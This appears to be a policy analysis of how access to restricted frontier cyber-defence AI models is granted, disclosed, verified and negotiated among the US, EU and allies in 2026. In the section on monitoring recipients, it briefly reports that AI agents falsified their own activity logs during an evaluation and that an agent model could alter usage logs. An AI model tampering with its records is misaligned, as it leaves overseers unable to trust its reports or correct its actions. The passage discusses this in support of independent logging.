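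In the EU, most disclosure goes to regulators instead of the public. Providers that sign the Code of Practice send the AI Office a safety report on each model with systemic risk, normally by the time they place it on the market. The report has to describe the provider's safety measures, so it should mention staged access if that is one of them. The public sees at most a summary. The AI Office may therefore know more about a provider's access criteria than any applicant does, but it has little spare capacity to compare criteria across providers. The Next Web reported that the Office began enforcement with a team of 36.

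| Item | California, and New York from 2027 | EU reports to the AI Office | What Anthropic published about Glasswing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of each stage | Release date of the model | Possibly, if staging is a safety measure | Expansions as they happened |
| Selection criteria | General restrictions on use | Possibly in outline | Mainly how many people an attack could affect |
| Recipients by type and country | No | No express requirement | Eleven partners by name, later ones mostly as totals |
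| Refusals and reasons | No | No | No |
| Conditions for widening access | No | Possibly in outline | Better safeguards, without a measurable threshold |

The EU could add access decisions to these reports by revising the Code. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points where providers make judgement calls, from identifying risks to monitoring a released model. Providers would have to explain each decision and the principle behind it, but the Office would not tell them what to decide. One of her examples is Anthropic's choice not to give British testers Mythos 5.1 before release. The order in which customers receive a model would fit on the same list, and the Office could then see which providers' choices differed most from the rest.

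American companies could make a public promise instead. In October 2026 the White House and several leading developers released a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Londono (2026) welcomed it in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path towards self-regulation, but thought it left other questions unanswered. A similar commitment could include publishing regular figures on access. Outsiders would need a way to check whether companies had kept it, as with the White House promises of 2023.

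### A register entry for ENISA and Mythos

A public register of access decisions could be very simple. This is what an entry for ENISA would look like if it held nothing but dates:

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 |
| Negotiations over ENISA's access begin | Late May 2026, day not public |
| Anthropic offers access | 30 or 31 May 2026 |
| Selected partners get Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 |
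| US order bars foreign access | 12 June 2026 |
| US order ends | 30 June 2026 |
| ENISA and Anthropic agree terms | Not public |
| Selected partners get Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 |
| ENISA starts using Mythos 5 | Not public, but by 10 September 2026 |
| ENISA gets Mythos 5.1 | Not by 10 September 2026; no later date public |

The entry shows how long ENISA waited, how much of the wait fell under the American order and whether the agency had the latest version. Journalists had to piece this together from spokespeople and unnamed officials. Bloomberg learned of the offer from people who asked not to be identified. Even the start date is unclear, because Techzine dated the negotiations from late May, but ENISA had reportedly been in contact with Anthropic since April.

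The most useful addition to the public record would be the date on which the two sides agreed terms, because it would help explain the 72-day wait after the American order ended. If they agreed in late August, the negotiations took most of that time. If they agreed in early July, most of the wait had another cause, such as remaining American limits or ENISA's own preparations.

Dates alone can't explain a decision. This entry doesn't show what Anthropic asked of ENISA, or when ENISA met those conditions. It also leaves out the model's settings, and The Next Web noted that neither the Commission nor Anthropic had disclosed which configuration ENISA was testing. A reader would need an American agency's entry as well to find out whether ENISA fared worse. Informal government pressure might not appear in either entry. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser,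 2026) lists "closed-door pressure" among the tools Washington uses when a security concern arises, and a provider may be unwilling to record the date of a private phone call.

The provider holds the best information for such a register, but an EU body could start one without the provider's help. ENISA could publish the missing dates in its own entry, unless its agreement with Anthropic forbids this. Banks and hospitals could report when they applied and when they got an answer. The totals would be unreliable, because applicants with a grievance would be more likely to report and others would stay silent for fear of hurting their chances of access. Individual waiting times would still be informative. The Commission could include the register in its Blueprint without obliging providers to do anything.

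### How a provider checks its recipients

A provider needs to know who an organisation is and how well it protects its systems before giving it access to a model, and what it does with the model afterwards.

Identity is the easiest to check. A provider can look up the organisation in a company register, ask a national authority about it and require staff to log in through their employer's system. These checks show that an account belongs to an approved organisation, but not who is using it. Nationality is harder to check, as the worldwide shutdown in June showed. Even in a small programme, an approved American bank may employ French engineers and Indian contractors, so checking the bank's nationality would not satisfy an order that covers individuals.

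A provider can check an applicant's security by asking for certificates, inspecting its systems or hiring testers to try to break in. These checks can find weak passwords or missing logs, but they only show how secure the applicant is at the time, and an employee could still share an account a month later.

Monitoring use is hardest because attackers and defenders begin with the same requests. A provider can ask each recipient to register the systems it plans to scan and then investigate requests about anything else. This works well for software a bank wrote itself but badly for open-source software, which the bank has good reason to scan and an attacker can download. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists the heavier burden of proof for negative claims among the difficulties of checking AI agreements. The same difficulty arises here, since ENISA could use logs to show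 it scanned a particular system but could not easily prove that nobody had copied an attack and used it elsewhere.

Logs also reveal a recipient's unrepaired flaws to the provider. As a compromise, the recipient could keep the logs and let the provider inspect them only after an alarm. The recipient might then alter them, and so might the model if it works as an agent with access to the same computer. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI agents falsified their own activity logs during an evaluation, and argues that a separate system should record what an agent does.

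### How a recipient checks what it received

A recipient sees only a model's answers, so it has to infer from them whether it got the version it was promised. It can run a set of tasks and compare the model's score with the provider's published figure. On Anthropic's test of rediscovering known software flaws, Mythos 5.1 scored 78.3% and Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6%. A recipient that was promised 5.2 could run 100 comparable tasks and set a pass mark of 85. If the tasks are independent, 5.2 would pass about 95% of the time and 5.1 about 6%.

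Models with similar scores are much harder to tell apart. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 81.3% on the same test with its safeguards removed, only three points above Mythos 5.1. To tell these two apart with a 5% chance of error in each direction, the recipient would need about this many tasks:

[1.645 × (√(0.783 × 0.217) + √(0.813 × 0.187)) ÷ 0.03]² ≈ 1,900

If each task cost $20, about as much as each of Anthropic's runs over OpenBSD, the test would cost nearly $40,000. A hospital is unlikely to pay that. ENISA could run the test for everyone, but it would have to use several recipients' accounts, because a provider can serve different versions of a model to different customers.

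A low score doesn't prove that the provider broke its promise. The recipient may have used worse tools or given the model less time, or a safety filter may have blocked some tasks. Because Fable 5 sends some blocked requests to a weaker model, a test of it can measure two models. A provider could help by labelling every answer with the model that wrote it and any filter that intervened. A provider could also cheat by recognising a well-known test and using its best model only for that test, so recipients should use private tasks and repeat them at unannounced times.

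Secure hardware could provide stronger evidence. Some chips can sign a statement identifying the software they ran. An evaluator could take a digital fingerprint of the model it tested, and a recipient could check that the answers it received came from a model with the same fingerprint. This would show that the provider had not swapped the model, as long as the chip was secure and the signed statement also covered the filters. The provider would have to agree to install the system.

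Capacity is simpler to check, because a recipient can time the answers and count how many requests the provider accepts each hour. A hospital or bank would have to negotiate any minimum speed in its contract, whereas the Commission does not have to negotiate one for its evaluations.

### Who checks the provider's decisions?

An outside auditor could sample applications, including refused ones, and compare each decision with the published criteria. To test for national bias, the auditor could remove names and countries from the applications and ask a second reviewer to decide them again. A large gap between the two sets of decisions would suggest that something other than the criteria had influenced the provider.

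Published totals can't show whether a provider treats applicants equally without access to the application files. In a hypothetical case, a provider admits 80 of 100 American applicants and 20 of 50 European ones, which are rates of 80% and 40%. If exactly 80 Americans and 20 Europeans met the security standard, the provider may have treated everyone alike. If 40 Europeans met it, the provider turned away at least half of the qualified Europeans.

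The audit fails if the criteria are so vague that any decision fits them, or if the provider writes its reasons after learning that an auditor is coming. Rosenbacke and colleagues address the second problem for decisions inside AI companies by proposing that a company be required to record who decided, and who objected, before acting. A provider could likewise record a dated reason in an access file before each refusal. If it refused an applicant because of a confidential government request, the auditor might find that the applicant met every criterion and that the file gave no reason for the refusal. This would at least show that the published criteria had not decided the case.

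*Who Can Say No?* also proposes a supervisor inside each frontier laboratory with employee-level access, independent funding and the power to halt certain actions. It would require "every limit on access recorded and published", so that exceptions cannot build up unnoticed. This rule covers the supervisor's access inside the company, but it would be just as useful if applied to customers' access. A provider would then have to record refusals and also partial access, such as an older version, a stricter filter or a cap on use. Under such a rule, Anthropic itself would have listed that ENISA did not have Mythos 5.1, instead of leaving a Commission spokesperson to mention it.

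Even with a record of its decisions, a provider may only have to explain them. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish this from accountability, which also requires that a bad explanation can lead to correction or punishment. Without a right of access, an auditor could probably secure at most a promise from the provider to reconsider the application. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in this kind of record-keeping, though the distinction doesn't depend on that interest.

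The auditor's independence also matters, because a company that pays its auditor can replace it. The paper therefore suggests that laboratories contribute to a common fund run by an independent body. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation will produce meaningful oversight. The evaluators now working inside AI companies might be well placed to audit access decisions, but their published agreements cover model safety, not how companies choose customers.

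Martin and Kelly make a broader case for verification in a two-part article about competition between the United States and China. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) argues that mutual restraint in developing frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) argues that constraints on developing and deploying such models can be verified, reported and independently audited. If so, an auditor should also be able to check who received a model. But this would serve a different purpose, because a provider could satisfy a rule about restraint without giving anyone access to its model, including a European bank that wanted to use it.

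### Could disclosure do harm?

Attackers would learn from a list of recipients which accounts are worth stealing, and could learn from a list of refused applicants who lacks a strong defence. The second list is more dangerous because it draws attention to applicants, such as hospitals, that did not get the protection they applied for. A register should therefore never name refused applicants without their consent. The provider can privately give each applicant the full reasons for the refusal and publish only the number of refusals in each category.

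Even totals can identify a company. Malta has one national water company, so a register showing that one Maltese water company was refused access would identify it. Statistical agencies deal with this by merging small groups, and a register could likewise combine southern European utilities into a group of, say, ten. It would then reveal less about how a provider treated Malta, but that is a reasonable trade-off for protecting the company.

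Naming recipients puts them at less risk when they are large and already well-known targets. Anthropic evidently thought it safe to name its first Glasswing partners. For other recipients, the register could publish monthly totals and add names later, which would give applicants timely information without immediately exposing individual recipients. If it published only names, after a six-month delay, the model could have left the frontier by then, and the names would be useless to anyone seeking access to it.

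Publishing detailed criteria might help an impostor pose as a hospital. A provider can publish who is eligible and how applicants must protect their systems, but keep its fraud detection methods secret. Banks similarly publish their requirements for opening an account but not their fraud checks.

Trade secrecy is a weaker objection to publishing totals than to publishing names, because a competitor learns little from the number of Belgian banks in a programme. A list of customers or a breakdown of computing capacity is more sensitive. Under SB 53's sensible rule for its own reports, a developer may remove trade secrets and security details, but it must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why, and it must keep the full text for five years. Rosenbacke and colleagues would also require a company to state how long it will withhold information. They accept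 that some evidence must stay private, because a record of a decision can also describe a weakness, but they would not let a company hide that the record exists.

Publishing figures can also change behaviour for the worse. The same paper mentions surgeons who keep their death rates down by refusing the sickest patients. A provider judged by the number of misuse incidents among its recipients might admit only rich, well-protected banks. One judged by its refusal rate might privately advise weak candidates not to apply, and that advice would appear in the register only if the candidates reported it.

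## How could allied states secure access together?

No public agreement between governments promises an ally access to a frontier model. The statements US allies signed in 2026 cover evaluation, shared research and supply chains. A binding agreement with the United States could give allies notice, equal timing and a way to contest a refusal. Such an agreement would have helped for much of 2026, though Washington would probably override it in an emergency. Allies have some bargaining power through their markets and chip industries, and they can fall back on open-weight models, though these trail the frontier.

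### What the existing forums offer

In its July action plan, the European Commission expects the Blueprint to "serve as basis for further international cooperation". It wants frontier models to stay both secure and available for trusted uses among like-minded partners. Its concrete proposals are narrower and would not give a bank in Japan or the Netherlands access to a model. In the G7, the Commission will promote common standards and evaluation. In its talks with individual countries, it will give priority to evaluating models, protecting infrastructure and fixing flaws.

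The G7 came closest to discussing access for use. Its summit in Evian, France, opened on 15 June, three days after the US directive that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models. Rose, Rinke and Payne (2026) reported in *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* that delegates discussed, mainly with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, exempting a limited number of "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies. According to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026), Commission President Ursula von der Leyen argued that both sides would gain if the EU used the best models, because the US and EU financial systems are connected.

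The G7 leaders put little of this in writing. In their *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), they asked finance ministers to discuss the risks of frontier AI and a group of cyber experts to share more information. They also urged all countries to "avoid arbitrary export restrictions", but that passage was about energy. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, noted that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, expected progress on wider access within weeks. Commerce soon lifted its restrictions, but the G7 does not appear to have published a trusted partners scheme since.

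The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed an American-led alliance to set AI rules, and Canada supported the idea, according to *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026). They made the proposal at a lunch that produced no binding outcome.

National AI institutes cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which the UK AI Security Institute coordinates. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States founded it in 2024 under another name. Members develop common testing methods, but membership doesn't give an institute the right to access a company's model. For their first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could download.

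*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that leaders from 21 countries and the Commission called in September for mandatory testing before release, by outside experts with enough access to judge the risks. They also wanted countries in every region to be able to draw on trusted evaluations. The United States, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign.

Nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, signed the second text, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), on 9 November. The American government did not sign this one either. Developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them to judge when it is appropriate. The signatories want AI to be widely available, but the declaration has no clause on who may use a restricted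 model.

Washington has focused on Pax Silica, the supply-chain initiative it launched in December 2025. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), the United States and nine partners signed a declaration in San Francisco on 15 November that sets up five working groups, including one on adopting advanced AI and one on protecting technology. *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网, reported that the declaration contains principles but no common control list or legally binding export limits. It added that some EU members feared the American rules were broad enough to restrict Europe's own technology policy. The partners agreed to help keep sensitive technology from adversaries, but the United States did not agree to supply it to them in return.

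Bilateral deals are no more reliable. In late 2025 the United States signed non-binding technology agreements with Britain, Japan and South Korea that covered research, standards and trade in AI. By December it had suspended work on the agreement with Britain because of wider trade disputes.

| Arrangement | What it offers allies |
|---|---|
| The Blueprint's international role | Discussion of common criteria |
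| G7 leaders' statement, June 2026 | Discussion and information sharing |
| G7 trusted partners idea | Access for use, but no published agreement |
| Network of AI institutes | Shared evaluation methods, with no right to a model |
| Call by 21 countries, September 2026 | A demand for access for evaluation |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | A qualified promise to support evaluation |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | Cooperation on supply chains and protecting technology |
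| US technology deals with Britain, Japan and South Korea | Cooperation on research, standards and trade |

### How did allies outside the EU fare?

Britain was the most successful at securing access to evaluate models, although its institute lost early access for several weeks in the autumn. It had expert testers whose results the companies valued, and a minister who lobbied Washington.

In Japan and South Korea, the best-documented access went to large companies. Samsung, whose software and chips are in devices worldwide, met Project Glasswing's selection test and joined in June. *Banks in Japan Turn to AI for Cyberdefense* (Amari, 2026) described Japanese banks working with Google and Anthropic to use frontier models against cyberattacks. A bank can do that with a public model such as Fable 5, so these partnerships are weaker evidence of special access than Samsung's place in Glasswing.

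Much less is public about Canada, Australia and India. Anthropic named few of Glasswing's later members, so the others may have included organisations from all three countries. None had a testing body as close to the companies as Britain's.

Formal alliances seem to have done little to secure access. Britain, Canada and Australia belong to the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing group that also includes the United States and New Zealand, but the June directive shut out their citizens along with everyone else's. Membership of Pax Silica didn't help either. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reported that 35 countries signed an American-backed declaration on the opportunities of AI on 25 June. The next day, Commerce restored access to Mythos 5 for American organisations only, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’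 US organizations* (2026).

The differences between allies therefore came mostly from what each could offer a provider: skilled testers, a very large customer or widely used software. An ally with none of these would gain most from an agreement between governments.

### What would a binding agreement contain?

An agreement would need a list of organisations in each country, chosen by a procedure both governments accept, and rules for how the home government may treat them. The illustrative time limits below show what such rules could have changed in 2026.

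| Clause | Possible rule | Likely effect in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 14 days' written notice, with reasons, before a listed partner loses access. In an emergency, immediate suspension for up to 7 days, renewable once | The June suspension would have ended by 26 June instead of 30 June |
| Equal timing | Listed partners get a model on the same day as similar American organisations | Partners could have had Mythos 5 back on 26 June, and Mythos 5.1 about five weeks sooner |
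| Security standards | Each government accepts the other's security certificates | ENISA and Anthropic would have had less to negotiate |
| Disputes | A joint panel, cleared to see secret evidence, rules within 10 days | Britain could have contested the September request without private lobbying |

A clause on equal timing would have been worth more than one on notice, because the directive lasted only 18 days, while American organisations' lead over allied ones lasted much longer. Equal timing would also be the hardest clause to obtain, since the White House has said it wants to secure American systems first. A compromise could cap the American lead at, say, one week.

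The panel's members would need clearance to see secret evidence. Without it, they could do little more than accept the home government's word.

Such an agreement would bind only governments, so a provider could still refuse a listed hospital for its own reasons. Governments would have to pair the agreement with contracts that providers sign or with national laws. They could also start smaller. RUSI suggests agreeing first on a shared vocabulary, minimum disclosure and published criteria for a "trusted" designation, and leaving formal standards for later.

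In 2024 the US State Department dropped its licence requirement for most defence trade with Australia and Britain, after finding that their export controls were comparable to its own. Approved companies in the three countries can now exchange most military technology without applying for a licence each time. A list of approved AI users could work in the same way. Allies would probably have to meet a similar condition, by copying American rules about passing the technology on.

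### Who counts as an ally, and who decides?

The forums of 2026 include different groups of states. Canada belongs to the G7 and signed both the September call and the Paris Declaration, but it was left out of Pax Silica, which includes Kazakhstan. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* records criticism of the initiative for that omission. India signed the San Francisco Declaration but neither of the texts on evaluation, while Australia signed the San Francisco Declaration and joined the September call.

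In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule on exports of advanced chips and the weights of the strongest closed models, with the most favourable treatment reserved for 18 allies. These included only ten of the EU's 27 members and left out Poland, which hosts thousands of American troops. The Trump administration scrapped the rule in May 2025, before most of its requirements took effect.

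That episode is a warning for the EU. The Commission can write a common Blueprint, but the United States can still sort member states into different groups, and Chatham House observes that the Trump administration prefers bilateral partnerships. A Dutch bank might then get a model months before a Polish bank does, although the two share a payment system and an attack on either could spread to the other. EU members would do better to insist on a single agreement, but the Netherlands and Germany might be tempted by earlier bilateral agreements.

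At present the home government decides who gets access. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described places in the trusted partner programme as among the most sought-after in American business, even though outsiders did not understand how it worked. RUSI argues that "trusted partner" is a political label used in place of a technical standard. A published test would be fairer. A country could qualify if it punishes people who pass a model on to adversaries, inspects the security of its listed organisations and reports incidents within a fixed time. The United States would still decide whether a country had met the test, but an ally that failed would know what to fix.

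### Why would the United States sign, and would it keep its word?

The United States has commercial reasons to sign. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who runs Pax Silica, said in remarks published by the Hudson Institute that the country must "ensure American-led systems are the global default". Foreign customers are less likely to build on a system they could lose overnight. China is also competing for them. On the last day of the G7 summit, Stan (2026) reported in *China pitches free AI for the developing world* that China's top diplomat had called for a global organisation for AI cooperation.

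Allied access also matters for American security, because American banks and armed forces depend on allied networks. An unrepaired flaw in a German bank can therefore harm the United States too. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that more than 100 senior American and allied cyber experts asked the government to lift the June restrictions within a week. It also argues that the United States cannot run a credible export control regime for frontier AI alone, because allies make essential parts of the supply chain. Existing export control groups are poorly suited to organising such a regime because they have many members, decide by consensus and update their lists slowly.

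Keeping the agreement in a crisis would be harder. A US treaty needs the support of two thirds of the Senate, so the government would probably use an executive agreement, which a later president can abandon. Any version would also contain an exception for national security. World trade rules have one, and in 2022 a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel found that US steel and aluminium tariffs did not qualify for it. The United States rejected the ruling, saying the WTO had no authority to second-guess its security decisions.

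Even close allies have lost privileges they thought were settled. Canada had long been exempt from many American arms export licensing requirements, but the State Department cut back the exemption in 1999 because it feared that weapons technology was leaking to other countries. The department restored most of the exemption in 2001, after Canada tightened its own laws.

An agreement would therefore give allies little protection against an order like the one in June. But the directive was not in force for most of ENISA's wait, and Britain lost its early tests because of a routine policy. In ordinary times, an official who wanted to put American companies first would find it harder if a signed agreement forbade it and an ally could demand reasons within days.

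### Virus samples in exchange for vaccines

The closest precedent for the missing part, a contract that binds companies, comes from influenza. Laboratories around the world send flu samples to a network run by the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, and manufacturers use strains from the network to make vaccines. In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu. It had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain, and objected that poor countries gave away samples and then could not afford the vaccines made from them.

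The 2009 swine flu pandemic supported the complaint, because rich countries had already reserved most of the vaccine. In 2011, after four years of negotiation, WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. It works as follows:

1. Countries share samples of flu viruses that could cause a pandemic with WHO's network, under a standard agreement between laboratories.
2. A company that wants those samples signs a contract with WHO.
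3. A maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs accepts at least two commitments from a menu of six. It can donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine to WHO as it produces it, or reserve at least 10% for WHO at an affordable price. It can make similar promises about antivirals, or license its technology to WHO or to manufacturers in developing countries. WHO may accept between 5% and 20% of vaccine output instead of 10%.
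4. Companies that use the network also pay towards it every year. Together they owe $28 million, about half of what the network cost to run when the Framework began.
5. In a pandemic, WHO distributes the supplies according to risk and need.

The Framework is a resolution that does not legally bind governments, but the contracts bind the companies that sign them. Large manufacturers such as GSK and Sanofi have signed, and WHO has secured a claim on roughly 400 million doses of pandemic vaccine. So a non-binding agreement between states can produce binding obligations for firms, which the Blueprint lacks.

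Companies signed because they needed the samples, and the network was the quickest lawful source. The terms were also acceptable. A company could choose the commitments that suited it, had to supply doses only in a pandemic, and could sell some of them. Signing did not put it at a disadvantage to its competitors, who had to sign similar contracts to get the same samples.

The supply promises are untested because no flu pandemic has occurred since 2009. As with an AI contract, a government can also block them by stopping exports. In 2009 Australia made the manufacturer CSL meet domestic demand before it exported swine flu vaccine to the United States. In 2021, during a severe wave of Covid-19, India held back vaccine exports by the Serum Institute of India, which an international programme was counting on to supply poor countries. The samples also provide less leverage now that a laboratory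 can build a vaccine strain from a published genetic sequence.

The trade itself is the hardest part to copy for AI, because no ally holds anything that Anthropic or OpenAI needs as directly as a vaccine maker needs a virus. European governments could offer large contracts and perhaps realistic places to test. The Commission plans to expand its "cyber ranges", which simulate systems such as power grids so that failed experiments do no damage. A provider might value these, but it could build its own or use American ones.

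Access to AI models differs from vaccine supply in other ways too. Vaccine makers are spread over several countries, so one export ban does not stop them all, whereas the US government can order every leading American provider to stop. Countries also keep the doses they have received, while a provider can end structured access at any moment. And a provider has to worry that someone who gets into a hospital's account will use the model for an attack, a risk that supplying the hospital with vaccines does not create.

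Access to AI models is easier to share than vaccine doses, because a French bank can use a model without taking it away from an American one, provided there is enough computing power. A provider could promise to reserve 10% of the capacity it devotes to its restricted model for listed allied defenders, at its normal price. Governments could require this promise from any provider that wants public contracts, which would give them a small version of WHO's bargain.

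### What nuclear cooperation adds

Article IV of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty gives its members a right to take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology. In return, members without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and to accept inspections. An AI agreement might similarly offer access in exchange for safeguards. But Article IV doesn't oblige any particular country to deliver a reactor or fuel, and suppliers still decide case by case.

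A direct promise of supply can fail too. In 1963, the United States agreed to fuel India's Tarapur nuclear power station for 30 years. India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 1974 it tested a nuclear device. In 1978, Congress barred nuclear exports to countries that refused full inspections, and American deliveries ended within a few years. India kept the station running because another supplier, France, was available and the United States agreed to let it take over in the early 1980s.

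Since 2019 the International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out the inspections, has kept a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for eligible countries whose normal supply breaks down for political reasons. Allies could ask for an AI equivalent, such as an older restricted model held on secure servers in Europe that defenders could switch on during a cut-off. The United States would have to approve the export of the weights, and storing them at another site would add a risk of theft. Even so, the United States might find this easier to accept than a promise never to interrupt access to its newest models.

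### What can allies bargain with?

Joint purchasing, which the Commission plans to explore, is the simplest tool. One contract for 500 hospitals would save each from negotiating alone and could get them a lower price. But joint purchasing cannot create supply. With Covid-19 vaccines, the EU expected 300 million doses from AstraZeneca by the end of June 2021 and received about a third, because the contract required only "best reasonable efforts". The Commission went to court, and a Belgian judge ordered the company to deliver 50 million more doses by late September or pay €10 for each missing dose.

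Joint buyers could ask for better terms than any hospital could get alone. RUSI notes that Microsoft has publicly promised to go to court if any government orders it to suspend its cloud services in Europe. Buyers could demand the same promise from Anthropic and OpenAI, along with refunds and help moving to another supplier. No court tested the American government's authority in June. A provider that had promised to sue would have to challenge that authority in court, though it would still obey an American order while the case ran.

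The EU has about 450 million people, so providers want to sell there. This gives Europe influence over companies, but only indirect influence over the American government, which acted in June despite the lost sales. Carrying out a threat to close the market would also hurt Europeans first, since they would lose the models they already use.

Chip-making equipment appears to be allied states' strongest source of leverage, but it would be hard to use. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and German and Japanese firms supply essential parts and materials. ASML sells to chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, so an embargo would hurt other allies before it affected an AI provider. Chipmakers could also keep using their existing machines for some time. ASML makes the light sources for its machines in California, which gives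 the US government a way to retaliate.

The equipment is more useful as something to offer. The United States wants the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to apply its restrictions on China, and each new restriction costs their companies sales. The three governments could make further cooperation depend on access for their own defenders. The San Francisco Declaration's working groups would be a natural place to raise this. The German Marshall Fund proposes another, a transatlantic working group built on the cybersecurity agreement that the EU and the United States have committed to pursue. European governments missed an opportunity when they joined Pax Silica in June without publicly asking for assurance of access.

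### European and open-weight models

Building a rival European model would remove the need to ask for access, but not soon. The European Commission has awarded computing time to a consortium called EUROPA for an open-source model that works in all 24 official EU languages, and it is planning a joint research effort with France and Germany. In Britain, a group of companies that includes BAE Systems and Thales UK has announced a "fully sovereign" frontier model. None of these projects is publicly known to have produced a model that can find software flaws as well as Mythos. The German Marshall Fund reports steady growth at France's Mistral AI but considers full technological sovereignty unachievable. It expects Europe to move national security data onto its own systems and keep using American ones for most commercial work.

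Asian companies responded quickly to the directive. In *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on*, Constantin (2026) reported that Sakana AI of Tokyo and 360 Security of Beijing had launched models as alternatives before the ban ended. Their marketing doesn't prove that the models matched Mythos, but allies evidently have suppliers to try besides American ones.

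Open-weight models, which Washington cannot switch off, are the most practical fallback, and the best of them are Chinese. The German Marshall Fund thought them unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon, but reported that they could do most of what Fable 5 did. RUSI finds that some open models are approaching the frontier on cyber tests, but that closed models are still better at the hardest part, working out how to exploit a flaw. It also cautions that the usual estimate, that open models are months behind, rests on disputed data. Governments are already building on these models. Singapore's national AI programme, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen.

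A lag of a few months matters a lot in cyber defence. Anthropic's restricted models became much better at rediscovering known flaws between September and November. Attackers can also download every open model on the day it appears, so a defender who relies on one gets no head start. A European hospital should still use an open model, since it will find many flaws that nobody has looked for. If a stronger model can find the flaws it misses, the hospital depends on someone with access to that model checking the same software.
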